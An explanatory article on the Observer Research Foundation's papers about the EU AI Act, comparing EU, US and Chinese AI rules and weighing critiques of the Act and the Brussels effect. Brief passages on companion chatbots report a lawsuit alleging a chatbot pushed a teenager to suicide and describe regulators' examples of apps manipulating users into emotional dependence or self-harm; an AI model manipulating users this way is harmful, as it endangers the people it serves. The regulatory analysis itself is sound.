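# The Observer Research Foundation on the EU AI Act and Comparative AI Regulation

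## ORF and the three sets of rules it compares

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank based in New Delhi, with affiliates in Washington and Dubai. Since early 2024, its authors have written a series of papers and commentaries on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Several start with the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, compare it with American executive orders and Chinese regulations, and discuss what India might take from each. All three sets of rules have changed since the series began, and the American one has reversed direction.

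### The institution and its authors

ORF dates from 1990, according to the MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Observer Research Foundation*. It grew out of the business group Reliance Industries. In 1986 the *Indian Express* ran articles accusing Reliance of manipulating its share price and evading duties, and Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanted a newspaper of his own. His son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, which reappeared in December 1989 as the *Observer of Business and Politics*, according to The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019). ORF's page on its trustees says that Baljit Kapoor, a founder member of ORF, had left the *Times of India* a month earlier to join the Observer newspaper group. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) says that ORF was created "under the watch of Dhirubhai Ambani" and that Reliance has been by far its largest donor over the years.

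ORF's published declarations list roughly 370 million rupees in domestic contributions between April 2024 and March 2025, including 225 million from Reliance. Reliance's money was core funding, which ORF can spend as it likes, while every other domestic donor that year paid for particular projects. Foreign donors, including the Gates Foundation and the US State Department, gave about 185 million rupees over the same period. Reliance therefore provided about 41% of all contributions. Microsoft, Google and Facebook's Indian arm, which all have a direct interest in AI rules, together gave about 3%.

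Reliance also has an interest, since it set up an AI subsidiary in 2025. The chief executive of the Reliance Foundation and the chief of staff in the Reliance chairman's office are both ORF trustees. Reliance, ORF's largest donor, would gain from rules that leave Indian developers room to grow. This is relevant when an ORF author argues for such rules, though it is not evidence that a donor shaped any of the AI papers.

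ORF's link with the Indian government runs mainly through the Raisina Dialogue, an annual conference on geopolitics that it has organised with the Ministry of External Affairs since 2016. The 2026 edition drew more than 3,000 people from 120 countries, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In a parliamentary answer published by the ministry, *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy* (2024), a junior minister listed the Dialogue among the conferences that the ministry takes part in and supports. The ministry also paid ORF about 15.5 million rupees for projects in the year to March 2025. The Caravan reported that Dhruva Jaishankar joined ORF to run its American initiative in September 2019, four months after his father became foreign minister. In March 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the government had approached ORF to build a democracy index that might counter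 India's falling scores abroad. Dawn carried the story in *India plans its own democracy index, after global rankings downgrade* (2024). ORF describes itself as independent, and formally it is, but it is close to the ministry.

ORF America, in Washington, opened in 2020. The Dubai affiliate followed in 2024, according to ORF Middle East's *About Us*.

ORF's Expert Speak pieces are short web commentaries, usually on a recent event. Issue briefs treat one policy question at greater length, while occasional papers and special reports are numbered research publications with abstracts and endnotes. The *ORF Publication Guidelines for Contributing Authors* invite outsiders to submit Expert Speak pieces, issue briefs and occasional papers, but do not list special reports. In every format the argument is the author's. Saran, Nandi and Patil's special report *Moving Horizons* (2024) comes nearest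 to an institutional position because its first author, Samir Saran, is ORF's president, but it too ends with a notice that the views belong to the authors.

The main works appeared within about eighteen months. Abhishek Khajuria's *The EU AI Act: A landmark in AI regulation*, an Expert Speak commentary, was published on 13 February 2024, before the Act became law. Two special reports followed that year. Rajan Luthra and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler's *'Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect'*, published on 24 May, proposes an alternative to following either the EU or the US. *Moving Horizons*, published on 28 June, proposes a framework in which regulators keep reassessing risks and escalate step by step. The fullest study of the Act itself is Yadav's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, an occasional paper from July 2025.

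The Observer Research Foundation has also published shorter pieces, most of which appear in its index of writing on AI regulation. Arvind Gupta, Aakash Guglani and Vibhanshu Ahluwalia gave a Global South perspective in an Expert Speak commentary in January 2024. Siddharth Yadav, who also wrote the occasional paper, contributed two Expert Speak commentaries, one in December 2024 on AI bias and one in March 2025 on how rivalry between the US and China was reshaping AI safety policy. Raj Shekhar criticised American export controls on AI in another that month. Sarah Box's issue brief, *The Road Ahead For U.S. Policy On Artificial Intelligence*, followed in April 2025. A second index, for the EU AI Act alone, adds a January 2024 commentary by Var Shankar and Phil Dawson on standards and certification.

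### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Pangotra and Soni's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gave Indian readers that date shortly beforehand. Yadav places the Act at the end of a 25-year shift in EU digital law. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service had to remove illegal content once it knew of it, but had no general duty to look for it. The data protection regulation of 2016 required companies to build in safeguards from the start. The AI Act follows the second approach, and most of its heavier duties apply before a company's product reaches the market.

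How heavy those duties are depends on what the AI is for. The Act sorts uses into four tiers:

- **Prohibited.** Nobody may use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that brings them unjustified or unrelated harm.
- **High-risk.** Software that screens job applicants is legal, but its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale.
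- **Subject to transparency duties.** A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal.** A spam filter carries no specific obligations.

A system can fall into the high-risk tier if it is used in one of eight listed areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. It can also do so if it is a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Yadav at one point adds a "moderate risk" class, which the Act does not contain.

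General-purpose AI models fall outside these tiers. The same large language model can help a translator, a recruiter or a fraudster, so rules based on use suit it poorly. The Act therefore puts separate duties on the model's provider, which must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

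The Act places additional obligations on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure in advance. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

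Yadav writes that models above the threshold "may also be deemed high-risk", but this confuses two of the Act's categories. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, whereas a model can pose systemic risk regardless of its use. A small program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even though it falls far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A very large model that only answers cooking questions could pose systemic risk in the Act's sense without being a high-risk system. The error matters because the two categories carry different duties, which apply from different dates.

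The Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Bengaluru that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer would fall under it. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, and so are those built solely for scientific research. A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

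Older accounts of the Act are most misleading about its timetable. The first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026, the date given in Policy Circle's *EU's AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* and other 2025 commentary. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, as the preface to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* notes. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Civilsdaily's *What India can learn from EU's AI reset*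 reads the change as an admission that AI moves faster than legislation, rather than as a retreat. Every ORF work named above predates the delay, and the high-risk tier, the part of the Act that ORF authors discuss most, does not yet bind anyone.

### The United States

American federal policy has rested on executive orders, which instruct government agencies and which the next president can cancel. President Biden signed the main order on 30 October 2023. It directed agencies to write guidance on safety testing, discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, it also required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. That threshold is ten times the EU's. This reporting duty was the order's strictest requirement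 for companies, and the order created no licensing requirement or ban.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order made American dominance in AI the aim of policy, told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's, and called for an action plan, which the White House published that July. Yadav, writing just before the plan appeared, draws a fair contrast between a deregulatory approach and Biden's stress on safety, accountability and transparency. But Yadav overstates the change by writing that the new administration scrapped the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan asked the institute to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation,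 diversity and climate change.

The reversal made the earlier ORF writing out of date. Khajuria's piece and both special reports were written while Biden's order was in force, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

Congress had set no federal policy on AI regulation when Yadav wrote, despite more than a thousand bills. States passed their own laws instead. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Trump, whose White House favours light regulation, responded in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal regulators, meanwhile, use older powers. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the leading AI companies under its existing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, and in October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported that month in "The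 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe".

### China

China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", the making of realistic fake audio, images and video, took effect in January 2023. Verma, Manohar and Banerjee's *Evolving AI regulation in the US, EU and China* (2025), an Indian policy brief, calls this approach more restrictive, citing compulsory disclosure of algorithms.

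The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are the text most often compared with the EU Act. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered from abroad. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This broad exemption means that a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size without being subject to the Interim Measures until it opens a service. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a company that uses an applicant-ranking tool only internally must still follow the high-risk rules.

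The content rules have no counterpart in the EU Act. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security or promotes ethnic hatred. Other duties are similar to EU rules. Providers must use lawful sources for training data, take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect users' personal information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

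Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Under a technical standard of February 2024, reviewers check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must pass. For a public chatbot, these requirements work much like a licence, although the word does not appear in the Interim Measures.

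Later rules have added to this structure. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put two labels on AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and includes commitments to support research and monitor risks more closely. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, with provisions on emotional dependence and protecting minors.

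## What ORF authors praise and criticise in the EU AI Act

Khajuria's commentary, which also circulates as CFISS's *With the AI Act, the EU has taken the first steps*, appeared in February 2024, two months after EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act and before the final text was available. Khajuria mostly approves of the Act. Khajuria calls its risk-based approach innovative, welcomes the help for small companies and the citizen's right to complain, and thinks that the Act balances police needs against individual rights. Khajuria's worries are practical, namely that high fines might stifle innovation and that governments with tight budgets might struggle to set up new regulators.

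The commentary is based only on the 2021 draft and press releases, and some of its details differ from the final Act. Khajuria expected every high-risk system to need a fundamental rights impact assessment before it reached the market, but the Act requires one only from some of the organisations that use such systems, mainly public bodies. Khajuria also treated deepfakes as a matter for voluntary codes, whereas the Act requires those who use AI to produce them to disclose this.

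### The merits Yadav grants

Yadav (2025), writing a year after the final text became public, reads the AI Act in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024* as the latest step in the EU's 25-year shift towards prevention. Two other steps came between the 2016 data protection regulation and the AI Act. The 2019 copyright directive made platforms seek permission from rights holders before showing what users upload. The 2022 Digital Services Act made platforms explain their recommender systems and required the very largest to assess and reduce the risks they create, but it did not impose a general duty to monitor users' posts. Yadav takes this as a sign that the EU was becoming more cautious about technology while remaining reluctant to over-regulate.

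Yadav wrongly writes that the AI Act "superseded" this earlier approach. The older laws remain in force alongside it, which matters for his argument about social media.

Yadav credits the Act with three main merits. It gives regulators clear priorities, whereas the United States has a patchwork of state laws. It imposes light duties on everyday tools and heavy ones on uses that could do severe harm. And it provides for regular review, so that legislators can correct a category that turns out to be wrong. For the first two merits, Yadav relies partly on the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who is more critical of the Act than this suggests. In a working-paper version of the same study, Ebers (2024) questions whether the Act is truly risk-based. His list of its faults includes the lack of a risk-benefit analysis, limited use of evidence and closed risk categories. Yadav later makes much the same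 criticisms.

The Commission must review the Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5 every year, but only Parliament and the member states' governments can change it. They have since done so through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The regulation's preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since 2024. The new ban supports Yadav's view that the Act can adapt, though the change required a full legislative procedure.

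### Harm that builds up slowly

Yadav's first criticism is that the Act treats harm as something that happens quickly, through one event or a few identifiable ones, when many harms develop slowly. For example, a recommender system that ranks posts by engagement tends to favour outrage, and over several years it may deepen political divisions even if no single recommendation hurts anyone. The Act lists systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but gives no example of how a system might do so. Yadav places ordinary recommender systems in the minimal-risk tier, and concludes that regulators will overlook long-term changes in behaviour.

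His premise about harm comes from Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), whose *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* examined the Commission's original proposal and made a narrower objection than his. The draft banned systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, if this was likely to cause someone physical or psychological harm. They pointed out that harm can accumulate without any single event becoming serious enough to prove, and that domestic abuse law had begun to recognise this by looking at patterns of control as well as separate assaults. They also doubted that the intent requirement would work, since few vendors would admit to wanting to manipulate anyone.

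Legislators changed the ban before adopting it. Article 5(1)(a) now covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, harm to groups as well as individuals, and systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to, but the harm must be "significant". The EU AI Act's *Recital 29*, part of the preamble that guides courts in reading the articles, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Yadav quotes from this recital when describing the ban, but leaves out these words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, add that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it, and tell regulators to consider cumulative effects when judging how serious a harm is.

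Yadav's criticism is four years out of date as a description of the bans, but it has more force elsewhere in the Act. The Act measures risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, though Yadav's paraphrase mentions only likelihood. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces this formula to a technical tradition that assumes risk can be calculated, and contrasts it with the rights the Act protects, such as human dignity, which are hard to quantify. The Act never defines harm. Its duty to report "serious incidents" centres on events, such as a death or a serious injury to someone's health, so a provider would have no obvious incident to report if the opinions of a million users shifted gradually.

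Yadav is also right that a social media feed will usually fall outside the high-risk tier. The listed category covers systems *intended* to influence votes, while a feed is intended to keep people scrolling. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made the related point that the draft largely excluded harm arising from how users interact with each other. The recital in the final Act still makes it hard to presume intent when the cause lies outside the provider's control.

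The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society and to submit to audits. Yadav describes the risk requirement early in his paper but leaves it out of his argument. Under the 2026 amendments, the risk assessments are the starting point for examining any AI system built into a very large platform. The EU therefore does not rely on the AI Act alone to address slow political harm, though the assessments may or may not detect it.

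### Bans on things that do not exist yet

Yadav's second criticism is that some of the bans rest on speculation. He writes that the Act names brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality as unacceptable risks, although no existing product could manipulate its user in the way the Act is meant to prevent. Current interfaces mainly help people recover movement, and promising research aims to restore sight. In his view, the Act is blocking useful medical technology because of imagined harm.

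Article 5 names neither technology. The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

- somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
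- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Brain interfaces and virtual reality appear only in the recital, as examples of what "could" make such manipulation easier. In its guidelines, the Commission describes a game with a headset that reads brain activity and secretly trains players to reveal their bank details, and states that the ban targets significantly harmful manipulation of this kind and "not machine-brain interface applications in general". Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, likewise tests such devices against four bans, which would make little sense if the Act prohibited them outright.

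Yadav suggests that the ban may be partly for show, serving to reassure the public and investors, and cites a respectable source, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. They found that the Commission's examples in 2021 bordered "on the fantastical". One involved an inaudible sound that kept truck drivers at the wheel for longer than was safe. But they concluded that the ban would have little practical effect, while Yadav thinks it will stifle innovation. A ban that applies to almost nobody can hardly hold back a whole field of medicine, so their argument gives his little support.

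The remaining criticism is that the Act creates uncertainty, because it does not define "significant harm" and regulators must decide case by case. A cautious investor might avoid a technology named in the preamble, even if the law allows it.

### A sight implant and a companion chatbot

Yadav thinks the Act threatens medical brain implants but treats recreational chatbots too lightly.

An implant could send a camera's signals to a blind patient's visual cortex, using AI to convert the image into patterns of stimulation. Yadav worries that the two-way connection with the nervous system needed to restore sight could, in principle, also carry hidden stimuli. But the patient wants to see these images and knows they are seeing them. The implant neither impairs informed decisions nor causes harmful behaviour, so the ban does not apply. The recital also protects lawful medical treatment carried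 out to medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent.

The implant would still face close regulation. It is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, and the system is high-risk if a failure of the AI could endanger the patient. The Act's duties for such products begin in August 2028 and add to the medical-device rules the manufacturer must already follow. If the manufacturer used the same connection to plant an urge to gamble, and patients lost their savings, Article 5 would forbid that use, but other sight implants would remain legal.

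Yadav puts companion chatbots in the limited- and minimal-risk categories, and cites a lawsuit alleging that a Character AI chatbot had pushed a teenager to suicide. An ordinary chatbot carries few duties beyond making clear that it is a machine, but one that manipulates its users can fall under the ban that Yadav criticises for its focus on headsets. The European Commission gives an example almost identical to his, a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The provider need not have intended these effects. In another example, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise without rest or water, and the ban applies because the provider took no suitable precautions. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists chatbots that promote self-harm.

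Both the implant and the chatbot are therefore lawful. The implant is strictly supervised, while the chatbot is lightly supervised but becomes illegal if it manipulates someone harmfully. The Commission published its examples five months before Yadav's paper.

A better argument from the same pair would be that companion apps should be checked before they go on sale. An outside body must examine the implant before any patient receives it, but nobody has to examine the companion app before release. A regulator who wants to use the ban must then establish manipulation, an impaired decision, actual or likely significant harm, and a plausible causal link between them. That is late for a product whose harm may take months to appear. This argument doesn't depend on misreading what the Act says about implants.

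### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Yadav's third criticism is that the Act lets experts decide how much AI risk is acceptable, although the public bears the risk. Following the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, he argues that trust in a regulation depends on trust in public institutions and in the process that produced the regulation. If experts judge risks differently from the people exposed to them, the rules may lose public support.

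His evidence largely concerns the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018. The group's voluntary 2019 guidelines listed seven principles for "trustworthy AI". Critics objected that industry had too many of the group's seats, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the share at two-thirds. They also report that members described industry pressure to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the group's recommendations. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the outcome "ethics washing", meaning a show of ethical commitment that allays public doubts without changing much.

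Yadav applies that charge to the Act, but Metzinger made it against the voluntary guidelines, in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The Act does contain red lines, backed by large fines. An elected parliament and national governments negotiated the bans and the high-risk list, so "experts decided" is a poor description of how they came about. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) still see complex questions about the Act's democratic legitimacy.

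Yadav's argument fits the high-risk tier better. Providers there must reduce risks to an acceptable level, and technical standards are supposed to explain how. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, note that industry-led organisations develop these standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official ones. A committee that few voters have heard of may therefore decide, in practice, how thoroughly an employer must test its hiring software for bias. Yadav discusses standards only as an example of delay, so he misses what is probably the strongest support for his argument.

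Yadav was right about the delays. In July 2025, he reported that the European standards bodies expected to finish about a year late, and that member states were behind in appointing the authorities that protect fundamental rights. He took this as a sign that they lacked shared priorities. A year later, the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, citing late standards and late national authorities, and conceded that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected". Khajuria's early doubt about setting up regulators in every country looks sensible too, though the amending law does not list budgets among the reasons for the delay.

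Yadav treats the delays as part of a larger problem, that the EU is writing rules for an industry it has largely failed to build. He notes that none of the ten largest AI companies is headquartered in the EU, and that startups leave for countries where investors take more risks. He argues that rules alone can't make up for a lack of funding, computing power and energy. He is criticising European economic policy more than the Act's design, and postponing the high-risk duties does little to address that criticism.

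### The military exemption

The fourth criticism, which needs the least correction, is that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights yet exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Yadav, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked in 2022 for the removal of these exemptions, but Parliament did not take up the request. He finds it hard to see a principle in a law that exempts weapons while banning headsets that do not yet exist. He is right about the weapons, but his point about headsets rests on the misreading described above.

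Yadav blames the exemption on the wish to harmonise rules across the EU. The more direct reason is that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a commentary from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, accepts this justification but still wants the exemption reconsidered. It warns that governments could use national security to excuse surveillance, particularly of marginalised groups, and suggests encouraging member states to adopt non-binding guidelines for military AI. The treaties would allow such guidelines. The exemption is also narrower than Yadav implies when he groups law enforcement with national security. Policing is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and the Act still covers a system that serves both the army and the police.

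### Yadav's recommendations

Yadav ends with four recommendations, the last of which concerns international cooperation. None deals with the military exemption.

He wants future versions of the Act to cover cumulative and long-term harm to individuals, groups and democratic processes. He suggests using realistic scenarios to show companies what the law forbids, and a forum of economists, human rights scholars, social scientists and technologists to grade different kinds of harm. The recital and the guidelines already do part of this for manipulation. The proposal would add most to incident reporting and to the election category in the high-risk list.

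Yadav asks the EU to explain fully why a use is unacceptable and to develop evidence-based methods for showing when a system crosses that threshold. The Act's categories are easy to confuse, and his own paper confuses them. It calls the most heavily trained models potentially "high-risk", an error noted earlier, and puts large language models in the lighter tiers. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* describes such models separately from high-risk systems.

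Clearer thresholds, however, can miss some kinds of harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds parts of the EU's definition of a serious incident too vague to test in practice, and compares it with SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers. That law sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone can apply them, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both. Yadav wants the Act to catch slow, scattered harm of this kind, which a single numerical threshold is likely to miss. The EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms offer a compromise, with several lower thresholds for the share of customers affected, the duration, the number of countries and the cost. Yadav does not discuss how his first two recommendations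 might conflict, but satisfying both would probably require a similar approach.

Yadav proposes online consultations on new rules and forums where citizens, consumer groups, academics and civil society organisations can question the trade-off between innovation and risk. These would give the public more say over future bans and high-risk uses. They would have less influence on the technical standards, because he does not propose adding any of these groups to the committees that write them.

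## Whether EU rules will spread, and how the US and China compare

The flaws in the EU AI Act matter more to the rest of the world if its rules spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of spread the "Brussels effect". ORF papers often use the term, but it is narrower than EU influence in general, and scholars disagree about whether the effect will happen with AI.

### What the Brussels effect requires

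*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) sets out the conditions under which, according to Bradford, companies follow strict EU rules even where the law doesn't require it. The EU has a large consumer market, regulators who can write and enforce detailed rules, and a habit of setting high standards. Producers cannot easily take their business elsewhere (inelasticity), and they cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else (non-divisibility). A company in this position therefore meets the EU standard everywhere.

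The Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply EU standards worldwide, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, produced both. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and legislators in California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy laws.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, divide the company's choice into two steps, first whether to stay in the EU market and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. For example, an American firm that sells hiring software might have to add record-keeping for its European customers. If customers in Ohio don't mind the records, the firm will probably sell them the same product. If the change makes the software slower or more expensive, the firm has a reason to keep a separate version for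 them.

They also describe four ways laws spread. A government may copy the EU's rules because it expects them to work, or because the EU promotes them in international bodies. The EU may make trade easier for countries with similar rules. Companies that already comply may also lobby their home governments to impose the same rules on local competitors, so the de facto effect can lead to the de jure one.

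Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, insists on separating the Act's legal reach from other kinds of EU influence. A Bengaluru firm that ranks applicants for a German employer is legally required to follow the Act. Its compliance is evidence for Bradford's theory only if it also follows the Act when working for its Indian clients.

### Yadav's two predictions

In his July 2025 paper, Yadav predicts that the Act could become a template for other governments, much as the GDPR did. He also predicts that, "unlike the GDPR", it may do little more than delay the arrival of foreign models in the EU and push European firms towards more permissive markets.

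The two claims are compatible if the one about a template refers to laws and the one about limited impact refers to companies. Brazil's legislators could copy the risk tiers while an American developer sold a restricted model in Europe and an unrestricted one everywhere else. Yadav does not draw this distinction, though, and if he means "little impact beyond" Europe's own market literally, the EU rules could not be a template either. If companies do not comply worldwide, the rules also lose one of the four routes by which they could spread into other countries' laws (the de jure effect).

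Yadav makes his pessimistic prediction because the leading AI companies are almost all American or Chinese. The same was largely true of the internet platforms, but the GDPR still changed their behaviour. Bradford's conditions depend far more on where a company's customers are than on where it has its head office. For the same reason, a European startup that moves to California escapes the Act only if it also gives up its European customers. Yadav's argument is stronger if he means that founders will leave for funding, but that would happen with or without the Act.

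He also reports that the US Mission to the EU called the code of practice for general-purpose models a "proxy tariff" on American firms. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are mandatory.

### Forecasts and early evidence

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the Commission's draft in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. The de facto form seemed most likely for high-risk products sold by multinational companies, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Much depended on what they call "early forking", where a rule changes how developers must design a system from the start, so keeping two versions means running two development projects.

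The Commission estimated that the draft would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned gave estimates as high as 17%. Companies might comply everywhere if the increase is near the lower estimate, but an increase near 17% could make it worthwhile to build a cheaper version for other markets.

Crum doubts that the Act will set a global standard, partly because companies can easily vary AI products by country, as a car maker can when it adapts a model. Users can also switch AI models more easily than they can leave a social network. He cites the policy researcher Alex Engler, who made a similar point about phone apps in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Crum also argues that the Act is mostly procedure. Another country could easily copy the ban on social scoring, but the high-risk rules depend on standards that European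 committees have not finished.

Crum is more convincing about applications than about the models they run on. No developer wants to train a frontier model twice, so if a company fixes a dangerous flaw because of a test the Act required, users in India get the safer model too. But much of what the Act requires of model providers is documentation, which a company can prepare for Europe without changing what it sells elsewhere. Some duties may therefore spread more than others, roughly as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted.

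Crum proposes "experimentalist governance" as an alternative to the Brussels effect. Under this model, governments facing the same uncertainty try different rules, watch the results and borrow from each other. Yadav's fourth recommendation fits this model better than it fits Bradford's Brussels effect. He wants the EU to open a liaison office for technology diplomacy and form working groups with countries such as India and the UAE, which would align risk categories and help users seek redress across borders.

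The first large set of company data appeared in 2026. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures had headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 2026). The Foundation used the same dataset for *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a report with UNESCO.

Of the 2,973 companies examined, 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. The 47% of citing companies based outside the EU amount to only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them are American. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

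Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company follows it voluntarily. Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also that it binds foreign firms whose systems are used in the EU. Technology firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and many of them probably have European customers. To find a de facto Brussels effect, researchers would need to know how these companies treat customers outside Europe, and a mention in a disclosure doesn't show this. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

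An opinion article on the same data, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, is more hopeful. It cites access to the EU market, the Act's legal reach and its large fines, which are good reasons for a company to comply in Europe but not in Mumbai. Its better argument is that companies may find it too complicated to run separate governance systems for different markets. But it also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

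There is also little evidence of the de jure effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the main country to have followed the EU's blueprint, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Vietnam has since brought a comprehensive, risk-based AI law into force, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). But a risk-based law is not necessarily a copy of the EU's, and Siegmann and Anderljung point out that it is hard to tell whether a government is imitating the EU or responding to the same problem.

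Postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 makes copying them harder to justify, because until then other governments will have only the EU's reputation to rely on and no results to learn from. On the evidence so far, Yadav's comparison with the GDPR is too optimistic. His claim of "little impact" is closer to the truth, though not for the reason he gives.

### Biden's order and the Washington effect

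Observer Research Foundation authors interpret President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in quite different ways. In the commentary *Decoding Biden's executive order on AI regulation*, Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase write that it "compels" developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. They also see the order as an attempt to stay ahead of China, since it followed export controls on chips and a 2022 law providing $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. They doubt that an order alone can achieve much, because Congress had failed to legislate.

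Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler (2024), in *'Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect'*, treat the same order as an example of a "hands-off" philosophy, in which Washington relies on industry leaders to set their own limits. This is hard to reconcile with the reporting duties, which were mandatory for developers of the largest models.

However, the order did not require a model to achieve any particular result, so a company could report alarming results and still release it. "Hands-off" therefore fairly describes the rules on what companies could build and sell, but not the rules on what they could keep secret. Mishra and Fanase describe the duties more accurately, though they overstate the effect of federal testing standards when they write that these would "ensure" safety before release. Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler's description fits American policy better now that President Trump has revoked the order.

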